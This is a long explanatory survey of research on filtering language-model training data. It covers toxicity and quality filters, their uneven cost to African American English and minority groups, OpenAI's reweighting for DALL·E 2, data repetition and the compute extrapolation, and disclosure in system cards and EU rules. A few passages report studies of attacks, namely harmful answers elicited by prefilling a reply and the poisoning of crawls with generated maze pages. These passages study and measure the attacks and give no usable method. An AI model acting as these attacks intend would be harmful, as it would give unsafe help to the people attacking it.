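| All of C4, output filtered | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Filtering the training data clearly worked by this measure, but filtering the output worked better and required no deletions. Using both was better still, and with the strictest training filter and the output filter, the figure for toxic prompts fell to 8%. A company that runs its own model can use an output filter whatever it trained on, so for such a company a training filter is worth using only if it adds enough to the output filter.

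The strictest filter also made the model considerably worse in general. The model's loss was about the same as that of a model a third of its size trained on all of C4. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss on the least toxic documents rose by 0.17, which means the probability the model gave to each correct token fell by about 16% on average. The filter was meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, and on documents that Perspective rated as toxic, loss rose by 0.9 and the probability fell by 59%. The team saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets.

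### What human raters made of the output

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the results, so they also asked people to judge samples of the output, with at least three raters for each text.

The raters also found the filtered models less toxic. For prompts from tweets in African American English, the average rating fell from 0.11 with the ordinary model to 0.02 with the strictest filter, where 1 means every rater found every text toxic. For tweets in White-aligned English, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Each average comes from 100 texts and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but its direction matches the automatic scores.

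After the team had applied strong measures against toxicity, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored as highly toxic to be harmless. Among the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who keeps lowering the score at that stage may mostly be teaching the model not to mention gay people.

Perspective's scores were also misleading about dialect. After filtering, it scored continuations as toxic for 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the White-aligned ones, but the human raters found no such gap. Most later studies of toxicity, including the 4chan experiment, also rely on automatic scores, so small differences in their results are open to the same doubt.

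### The cost to particular groups

Welbl and colleagues also measured whether filtering worsened the model more on some groups' language than on others'. They compared each filtered model's loss with the ordinary model's loss on the same texts.

The ordinary model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been easier for the ordinary model than those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but their loss rose the most of any ethnic group tested. Tweets in African American English were already much harder for the model than tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. These results suggest that when a filter removes more of a group's writing, the model gets worse at predicting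 that group's language.

A bias can also have little effect on the loss, particularly when a developer filters the output. Suppose an output filter gives each text that mentions women only a 1% chance of getting through. The probability of any such text then falls by a factor of at most 100. For a text of 500 tokens, that adds at most ln(100)/500, or about 0.009, to the loss per token. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least *ε*, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n*. Nearly all mention of women could therefore disappear from the output while the loss barely changed. So a small gap in loss between groups isn't evidence of fairness, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

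Correcting the model after pretraining has the same side effect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four such methods to GPT-2: training it further on harmless comments, steering its activations with a toxicity classifier, combining its predictions with those of a second model, and generating ten outputs and keeping the least toxic.

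They measured the damage with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". To compare dialects, they paired tweets in African American English with White-aligned versions of the same content. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. The ratio approached 400 as they strengthened the steering method that uses a second model.

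Crowdworkers also compared the corrected models' continuations with ordinary GPT-2's, and they judged that quality dropped more when the prompt was in African American English. The corrected models tended to change the subject, and Xu and colleagues compare them to Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

They blame the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the words for those minorities come to predict toxicity. The labels also carry the annotators' bias against African American English that Sap and colleagues found. If they are right, switching from filtering to later correction won't remove the problem as long as the labels are the same. Welbl and colleagues also don't think the trade-off is unavoidable, and they hope less biased classifiers will reduce it.

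### Less toxic output, weaker understanding

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of training experiments on these filters. The researchers trained 28 models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion parameters, varying one thing at a time. They filtered for toxicity with Perspective, at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, and for quality with the classifier behind Google's PaLM, which favours text resembling books and Wikipedia. They also tried both filters in reverse, deleting the pages rated least toxic or highest in quality.

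Stricter toxicity filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognizing toxicity. The model that recognized it best was trained without the least toxic pages. Goldberg had predicted that filtering would weaken recognition in moderation tools. Welbl and colleagues had seen a milder effect after the strictest filter, when the F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the model's activations fell by 0.05.

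The models' ability to answer questions also changed. The table shows the average change across question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity, compared with a model trained on all of C4.

| What the filter removed | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic pages, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic pages, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic pages | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest-quality pages, mild setting | 91% | +2.5% |
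| Lowest-quality pages, stricter setting | 73% | +1.2% |
| Highest-quality pages | 73% | −3.1% |

Longpre and colleagues say the toxicity filters may have hurt performance simply because they left less text. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because their table shows that the stricter quality filter removed slightly more text and scores went up. The toxic pages probably contained something useful. In both C4 and the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average and scored higher for quality. In the Pile this is largely because of books, which are well edited and contain a lot of swearing and sex.

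That overlap may also help explain why quality filtering made the models more toxic. Removing low-quality pages leaves a higher proportion of long, well-written, sometimes explicit text. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality pages also made the models more toxic. A developer who filters only for quality shouldn't expect the model to behave better.

These experiments are less decisive than you might expect from so many. Most of the differences in the table are two or three percent, and the researchers ran each experiment only once because pretraining is so expensive. They also fine-tuned the models separately for individual tasks instead of turning them into assistants. They still advise quite firmly that pretraining should aim for a model that recognizes toxicity, and that other methods should later stop it from producing any. Li and colleagues later tested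 this approach with text from 4chan.

O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear loss of general ability after removing text about biological weapons. This fits their suggestion that a narrow subject is easier to remove than a trait.

### Whether less toxic data means fewer stereotypes

All of this concerns toxicity, or how well a model handles a group's language. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, directly tested whether filtering also weakens stereotypes, on a very small scale. They trained models on about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, transcribed speech and similar text. Each model took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, the 2018 model whose behaviour they were trying to imitate.

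The researchers measured bias with two sets of sentences, testing whether a model preferred a stereotyped version or one that went against the stereotype. A score of 50 means no preference. Automatic classifiers labeled about 3.4% of the training sentences as toxic or hateful. When the researchers deleted these sentences, bias fell significantly and language ability fell slightly.

Bias scores tend to rise as models become more capable, so a filter could appear to reduce bias just by making a model less capable. Trhlik and colleagues controlled for this, as most experiments on toxicity filters do not, by deleting the same number of harmless sentences instead. Ability fell as much as it did when they deleted toxic sentences, but bias fell less, so the toxic sentences were responsible for part of the bias.

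Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because that model introduced its own biases. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence with a gendered word also helped. Before this, male terms were twice as common as female ones, an imbalance that toxicity filters aren't designed to detect. The copies made the collection about 59% larger, and bias stopped growing during training. Duplicating random sentences instead had only a small effect.

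These models learn by filling in missing words and are only distantly related to chatbots, so Trhlik and colleagues recommend checking any promising result on larger models. Their findings don't contradict Welbl and colleagues', because the two teams measured different things. A filter can weaken a model's preference for "women can't drive" while making it worse at predicting ordinary sentences about women. Whether that model counts as less biased depends on which of the two effects one cares about.

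### How deletion creates a bias, and how OpenAI corrected one

The clearest account of a filter introducing a bias is OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which concerns an image model. In 2022 OpenAI prepared hundreds of millions of captioned pictures for DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, and used classifiers to remove sexual and violent ones. The company preferred to remove too many, reasoning that it could teach the model something new later but that making the model forget would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the pictures, and most of those removed broke none of OpenAI's rules.

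To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. Both versions drew more men than women when asked for "a ceo", but the filtered version drew almost only men.

The captions showed why, since filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that women appeared in sexual contexts more often than men in the original pictures, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It gave the same two causes in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. Sexual content may also lead text filters to remove women disproportionately, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found pornographic actors heavily represented among the women whose mentions the harm filters removed.

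A collection with 1,000 captions for each word would have 860 for "woman" and 940 for "man" after filtering, so women's share would fall from 50% to 47.8%. That change seems too small to explain why nearly every chief executive in the model's pictures was a man. Presumably filtering removed a larger share of some kinds of picture than of others, or the model exaggerated the imbalance it had learned.

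To correct the imbalance left by filtering, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cthe pictures of cats and half pictures of dogs, and a filter deletes half the cat pictures and three quarters of the dog pictures. Dogs then make up only a third of what is left, and counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

In practice nobody had to list the affected groups. OpenAI took equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections and trained another classifier to guess which collection each had come from. The weight for a picture *x* is then

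*w*(*x*) = *P*(unfiltered | *x*) / *P*(filtered | *x*).

In the example, dogs make up half of the unfiltered collection and a third of the filtered one. The classifier should give a dog picture a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, so the picture gets a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A cat picture gets a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier that could recognize only broad categories. A very accurate one might have learned to imitate the original filter, and then it would not have helped restore the kinds of pictures the filter had made rarer.

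After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and on the examples where it had been biased, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model. OpenAI aimed only to undo the filter's effect and did not correct the unfiltered model's existing tendency to draw mostly men as chief executives.

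A similar correction could work for text without reliable dialect labels. At the deletion rates measured for C4, pages classed as African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight of White-aligned ones. But a weak classifier might miss a dialect that makes up a thousandth of the data. Reweighting also can't restore deleted pages. If a blocklist has removed every page with a reclaimed slur, giving extra weight to the group's other pages won't teach the model the friendly use of the word.

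### After post-training

Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024, used models with fewer than two billion parameters, and tested them before they were trained to behave as assistants. Newer studies haven't settled whether filtering out toxic text makes a large, fully post-trained model behave better.

Ordinary safety tests can't show much about whether filtering makes models less toxic or biased, because post-training hides the differences between models. In *Safety Pretraining*, before any post-training, a standard model complied with 44% of harmful prompts, while a model trained on filtered, rewritten and labelled data complied with 11%. Safety training hid this gap until Maini and colleagues trained the models further on mathematics. In that same test, strict filtering alone had made a model less safe. These experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and are still the closest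 thing here to a direct test.

A more basic objection is that a model might learn harmful behaviour from harmless text. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) raised this possibility, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Beyond Safe Data* with a 135-million-parameter model and an invented world of drugs and their effects. Some of the training text goes from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and the rest goes from an effect to a drug ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"). The researchers counted text as unsafe only if it went from a harmful effect to a drug, because such text tells readers how to cause the effect, whereas a patient has good reason to ask about a drug's side effects.

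They deleted all the unsafe statements and trained the finished model to refuse unsafe requests, but it still gave a harmful answer 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word or so of the reply, and 43% of the time after further training on harmless data. It had learned how to reason from an effect back to a drug from the safe examples, and had learned the dangerous effects from the side-effect warnings. Deleting the side effects as well brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. Inserting short safety judgments throughout the text worked much better than either filter.

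The researchers designed this world so that the harmful facts would follow from the harmless ones, so the experiment can't show how often that happens with real web pages. It does show that even an error-free filter may not be enough, and that a filter broad enough to block those inferences can also remove knowledge that people need.

Image generators give a similar result with real data. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), 16.6% of the pictures produced by models trained only on pictures that an automatic judge had classified as safe were still unsafe. Requiring four different judges to approve each training picture removed a further 14.7% of the data but lowered the unsafe share only to 13.6%. The filtering had almost no effect on picture quality. Later fine-tuning, even on only safe pictures, raised the unsafe share by about nine percentage points.

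## Whether quality filtering still helps as computing power grows

Developers delete most web text to make a model more capable, regardless of how this affects its behaviour. The DCLM tests showed that this filtering works at ordinary training budgets. But the longest of those runs used 2.6 trillion tokens, fewer than DCLM's filtered dataset contains, so text never ran short. A strict filter raises the average quality of the pages but leaves far fewer of them. A developer with enough computing power then has to train on the same pages repeatedly, and at some point it may be better to include lower-quality pages that the model hasn't seen.

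### How far a filtered dataset stretches

DCLM's pipeline starts with 240 trillion tokens and ends with about 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. Recent models have trained on more than 20 trillion.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured the cost of repetition by training more than 400 models with up to nine billion parameters. One with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. Beyond about four epochs the returns fell noticeably, and beyond about 16 they fell very fast. The researchers fitted a formula to this. If a dataset has *U* unique tokens and the model repeats it *R* times after the first pass, the training is worth about as much as

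*D*′ = *U* + 15*U*(1 − *e*^(−*R*/15))

fresh tokens. Four epochs (*R* = 3) are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, ten are worth 7.8, and 16 are worth 10.5. However long training continues, the total never exceeds 16*U*.

By this formula, DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens would be worth at most about 61 trillion fresh tokens, however often they were repeated. A run of 36 trillion tokens, the length of Qwen3's, would take nine and a half epochs and be worth about 28 trillion fresh tokens, which is a real but tolerable loss.

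The formula may be too optimistic for large models. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that having little unique text hurts larger models more. It also found that training methods matter a great deal. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, which makes it harder for the model to memorize its training text. For a model with 257 million parameters trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens, much stronger weight decay lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Also training the model on copies of the text with some words hidden helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

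Muennighoff and colleagues also tried relaxing filters. Training about twice on the quarter of their text that most resembled Wikipedia gave better test scores than training once on all of it. Removing overlapping documents and training four times on the rest did not improve them. They advised developers who are short of text to filter only noisy datasets.

### Early signs that a filter can be too strict

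A filter can be too strict even when there is plenty of text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, imitated GPT-3's filter at six settings. For each setting, Gao filtered enough of the crawl to leave 40 gigabytes of text, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it. As the filter discarded more, average accuracy on 13 tests rose, then fell. The strictest setting discarded 93% of documents, less than the 98.7% that Gao gives for GPT-3.

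Gao blames Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimize for it. GPT-3's classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles pages linked from Reddit. Filtering by that score mostly removes junk at first, but as the filter gets stricter it also removes good text of other kinds. Gao checked this by estimating how much of the filtered text resembled books. The share stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. DCLM later beat this early classifier, so a better one can probably discard more text before it starts to do harm.

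The first clear case of unfiltered data outperforming filtered data came from models that match pictures with captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) started with 128 million captioned pictures and applied the filter behind the LAION dataset, which kept about a tenth. Filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 points when models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, but beyond 450 million the unfiltered collection did better. By then, a model trained on the filtered set had seen each picture about 35 times, compared with three or four times for one trained on the unfiltered set. Milder filters also overtook stricter ones as training got longer. Goyal and colleagues concluded that choosing a filter well requires knowing how much computing power the training will use.

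Language models seemed to tolerate more repetition than this. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten epochs of DCLM's filtered dataset with one epoch of the RefinedWeb-style pages it came from, which contain ten times as much text. The repeated filtered data gave better results at every compute budget tested, provided that the researchers adjusted the weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the Core score after ten epochs from 48.9 to 52.3. A single epoch over ten times as much text of DCLM's quality scored 55.0, so repetition still lowered the score.

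Fang and colleagues thought that if text became much scarcer relative to computing power, a few passes over the RefinedWeb pages would probably start to beat heavy repetition of the stricter selection. They also found that DCLM's dataset has less variety than its size suggests. Near-copies made up 33% of a version built from part of the crawl and 83% of one built from 20 times as many files.

### What a quality classifier selects

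Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that quality classifiers only partly succeed in finding web pages like their examples of good text. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the pages a classifier ranked highest in a web dataset, keeping a smaller share each time. As the share shrank, scores on school science questions generally rose, but the models' loss on the classifier's good examples usually fell at first and then rose. With two sets of examples, the strictest filters produced models that predicted those examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

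This happens because such a classifier scores a page by dividing how common that kind of page is among the good examples by how common it is on the web. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 2% of the examples and 0.1% of the web. The ratio is 1 for recipes and 20 for physics problems, so a strict filter keeps the physics problems and drops the recipes, even though recipes are five times as common among the good examples.

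Pages selected by a classifier can be more useful for training than the good examples the classifier learned from. In one experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to build a large "good" dataset, then used that dataset as the good examples for a second classifier. A model trained on the top 1% of pages chosen by the second classifier scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for one trained directly on the good dataset. They think filters are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and they advise against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset.

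The strictest filters may therefore succeed partly because they favour pages that resemble exam questions. They will look less effective when compared on loss than on test scores.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto of Stanford asked whether a developer with enough computing power should filter at all. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simpler methods that make better use of computing power eventually outperform those built on human knowledge.

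Most filtering experiments fix the budget and ask which dataset gives the best model. Mohri and colleagues removed the budget. For a dataset *D*, they looked for

*L*\*(*D*) = the lowest loss over all model sizes *M* and training lengths *N*.

The researchers could not train on the whole crawl once, let alone several times, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, tuning the weight decay for each, until the loss stopped falling or the computing time ran out.

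With the smallest sample, they compared unfiltered text with five filters taken from DCLM's pipeline.

| Filter | Text kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules, including the three above | 13% | 87 million |
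| DCLM's full pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and text written by a language model. The first two are filtered web text, so the test did not obviously favor models trained on unfiltered data.

At 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained with the four looser filters and showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on unfiltered text started behind but then overtook those trained with any of the five filters. The larger the model, the less training this took. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with one billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

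Fourteen million tokens is a very small dataset for a model of that size, so the researchers also tested a DCLM-filtered dataset of 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left. Unfiltered text still gave better results. Scores on three question-answering tests were much noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

This is good evidence that filters discard useful text, but it's less clear which text was useful. The English filter alone removes 72% of the tokens, so much of the text the other models were not trained on was presumably ordinary writing in other languages. The experiment did not test the value of that writing separately from the value of spam or badly written pages.

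### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues tested how much junk a model can tolerate by adding their own to the training data. They invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and combined them into documents. Separately, they took extra pages from the crawl and shuffled the words within each page.

Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model. The random strings had almost no effect on larger models, and a small dose even seemed to help slightly. More surprisingly, at 330 million parameters, models trained with the shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the original sample alone after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model trained with the largest dose, about eight shuffled pages for every intact one, which was still improving when training stopped.

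A model can still learn something from a shuffled page, since "France" and "Paris" appear together whatever the order. But shuffled pages did some damage at the beginnings of documents. Before the first word, a model can't tell whether a page is normal or shuffled, and the advantage disappeared on that word.

### Why a large model can set junk aside

Mohri and colleagues explain these results with a simple network that multiplies its input by a matrix of limited rank. The rank *r* is the number of independent patterns the matrix can store. The data come from several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, so the input alone reveals the task. Each pattern has a strength σ, which is larger if its task is more common. The best possible network learns the *r* strongest patterns. Its error, apart from unavoidable noise, is the sum of σ² over the remaining patterns.

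Suppose junk has a pattern of strength 3 and two useful tasks have patterns of strengths 2 and 1. A network of rank 1 learns only the junk and has an error of 2² + 1² = 5 on the useful tasks. If the junk were filtered out, it would learn the stronger useful pattern instead. A network of rank 3 can learn all three patterns, so filtering doesn't help it.

Language models are far more complicated than this, so the argument only suggests why size might matter. It also depends on the network being able to recognize junk from the input, which is plausible for spam and random letters, but nothing in a well-written article marks a false statement as junk.

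### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ operations

Even the largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than DCLM's pool, so the researchers measured how the crossing point moves as the pool grows. To save computing time, they compared unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one epoch with the pool of 670 million tokens, three epochs with two billion and ten with 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer epochs. For a model with 80 million parameters, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text with the largest pool.

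Training a model with *M* parameters on *N* tokens takes *C* = 6*MN* operations (FLOPs), at the usual six per parameter for each token. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated the crossing point to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek's V4 model, and the other assuming four epochs. Both gave a crossing point near 10³⁰ FLOPs.

With 10³⁰ floating-point operations, a model trained on four epochs of the pool (9.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens) would have 10³⁰ / (6 × 9.6 × 10¹⁴), or about 174 trillion, parameters. If the same compute were used at 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters, since *C* = 6 × *M* × 600*M* = 3,600*M*², where *C* is compute and *M* is the number of parameters.

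| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs | 174 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |

The two methods give similar estimates of the computing power but describe very different models, and both are based on the same few crossing points. Even the smaller model would be more than 2,000 times the size of the largest one tested. The trends fit the measurements very closely, but a small change in slope would have a large effect when extrapolated that far, so the estimate of 10³⁰ could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

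The researchers estimate, based on figures from 2025, that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The crossing point is 2,000 times higher, at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030, a tenth of that amount. Until runs reach the crossing point, they expect filtering to remain important whenever computing power is the bottleneck.

With a smaller pool, unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at a much lower level of computing power. The billion-parameter results and the 10³⁰ estimate together imply that the computing power needed grows roughly with the square of the pool's size. If so, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs would already be enough for a pool of five or six trillion tokens. That pool is too small to matter for English, but if the pattern holds within a single language, developers working in a language with little text on the web may already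 be better off with very loose filters.

### What lower loss leaves out

A model with a lower loss predicts text better, which can include abusive text. Welbl and colleagues' filtered models were less toxic partly because they had become worse at predicting toxic text. Mohri and colleagues did not test whether their models wrote toxic text or preferred stereotypes. If the low-rank argument is right, a large model learns the junk but keeps it separate from the rest, so the right prompt might bring it out. A developer who stopped filtering would be relying on correcting the model later, as in the 4chan experiment.

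The argument from loss doesn't apply to dangerous subjects, because a developer who deletes text about biological weapons wants the model to predict such text badly, however much computing power is available.

Dropping the filters would at least restore the pages in African American English and by gay writers that C4's blocklist deletes, but it would not add writing that the crawler never collected.

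False statements are the clearest exception to the rule that more text helps. Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on enough pages that call Copenhagen the capital of France to learn that error. To see how common such errors are, they searched the crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics the figures were 2.80 and 0.23, and in world religions no page contradicted the answer.

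This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers chose subjects with rare, easily searched keywords, and few people have a reason to spread falsehoods about medical genetics exams. The result might be quite different for vaccines or cleaning a bathroom with bleach.

They also worked out that, in a simple model that answers by weighing similar training examples, filtering against false text improves the answer only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. Suppose 90% of the relevant pages are right. A filter that keeps 10% of the right pages and 5% of the wrong ones raises the proportion of right pages to 94.7%. One that keeps 1% of the right pages and 2% of the wrong ones lowers it to 81.8%. A very strict quality filter could lower it by accident if it favours confident, well-written prose.

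DCLM's pool also dates from before 2023, so it contains little of the machine-written text that has since spread across the web. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether such text will do harm. Some people now deliberately publish defective text to spoil AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. Two of the crawls held 36 of them, and one page reached FineWeb, among more than 443 million documents from those crawls. That amount is trivial, and the filters removed most of the maze's pages. But they could not tell its defective text from clean text of the same kind. The paper recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from.

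### Work since May 2026

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent check in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*. They trained some models on 1.6 billion different tokens from the unfiltered pool, and others on 50 million tokens from DCLM's filtered dataset, repeated 32 times to reach the same total. The unfiltered text gave the better result. With equal repetition, however, more strictly filtered text always did better. They concluded that a filter of intermediate strictness, with some repetition, would probably beat either extreme.

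They mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, now the dominant design for large models. These models have many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* covers only the older dense design, which uses all its parameters for every token. At 80 million active parameters, dense models could repeat text eight times with little harm, but the performance of mixture-of-experts models began to drop at four repeats and was worse than that of dense models at 32. Randomly switching off parts of the model during training reduced the damage, but nothing they tried fully made up for the lack of new text.

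This makes a strict filter less attractive, because the developer has to repeat the text that remains. It doesn't necessarily bring the 10³⁰ crossing any closer, since in that forecast unfiltered text also needs between four and 42 epochs to outperform filtered text. Nobody has measured where the crossing lies for these models.

*Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) tries to recover useful data from the low-scoring tiers of web datasets with better filters. It tests one property of the pages at a time by training models on 42.8 billion tokens, then combines the properties that helped most. The ranking of the filters stayed consistent in larger runs, which suggests that developers can still choose between filters using small runs, at least within that range. However, the extrapolation from the Stanford experiments suggests that a filter that performs best in every small test could still fall behind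 in a large enough run.

Developers with very large pools of data also have reason to loosen their filtering rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a team that started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. The team found that standard filters at their usual thresholds deleted a lot of good technical writing. It then sorted the pages into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, general English, and other languages, and filtered each group by its own rules.

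## What AI developers and governments do about training data

In its report on the Beam model, Reflection explained how it sorted its web pages and why it loosened its filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are among the largest AI companies, say that they filter their training data but disclose much less about how they do it. Since August 2025, a European law has required them to publish a summary of that data, although the required details are mostly about sources and copyright.

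### System cards

Companies usually release a model with a system card or model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. In its section on data, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers filtering in one sentence, which states that the training data went through a "data processing pipeline", partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI also attributes some of the model's better alignment to "the composition of our pre-training data", but the section on data doesn't explain what the company changed. Tice and colleagues got large effects by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, and OpenAI may have done something similar.

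OpenAI used to be more specific. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it reported using its moderation service and safety classifiers to remove hateful content, violence, child sexual abuse material and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wrote that filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", so it used filters as an additional layer of defence and did most of its safety work after pretraining, by testing and correcting the model. Bender and colleagues would agree about the limits of filtering, but they concluded that developers should choose sources more carefully.

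Filtering matters more for open-weight models, because users can remove safeguards added later. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to their model card, it filtered their training data for weapons knowledge, mainly dangerous biological information, by reusing filters from GPT-4o. The card doesn't compare the models with unfiltered versions, so outsiders can't tell how much the filters achieved.

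Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and describes the training data in one paragraph. The data was a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic cleaned it with methods that included deduplication and classification, but doesn't say in that paragraph what the classifiers were meant to detect.

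It also doesn't mention the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic a year earlier. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. If Anthropic filtered out weapons knowledge, either the filter missed much of it or the model inferred it from other text. Fable 5.1, the public version, has safeguards that block requests for such help. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. A company that wants to sell a model with advanced biology knowledge to some customers has a reason to keep that knowledge in the training data, though the card doesn't give this reason.

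Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists more of the harmful content that Google filtered out, including pornography, violence and material that breaks laws against child sexual abuse imagery. Google filtered this content "on a case-by-case basis", but the card doesn't explain how it decided each case. Google also removed duplicates, filtered for quality and safety, and followed robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers may not fetch. Google DeepMind's card for a later model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, gives no details about training data and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card.

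So all three companies filter for more than quality, and at least two have targeted more than pornography, as Baack wanted. But nobody could use these cards to repeat what Dodge and colleagues did with C4, because that would require the filter itself or at least a sample of the pages it deleted.

### The EU's training-content summary

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Providers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply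 for models that were on the market before the duty took effect.

Most of the six-page template covers where the data came from: public datasets, licensed or private datasets, crawlers, users, or other AI models. For crawled data, developers must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The template covers very little about filtering. Developers are asked how they respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining and how they remove illegal content. An optional box allows them to add other information about data processing. The template has no questions about quality classifiers, filters for offensive but legal text, or how much text a filter deletes. A developer who used C4's blocklist could complete the form without revealing whose writing the list removed.

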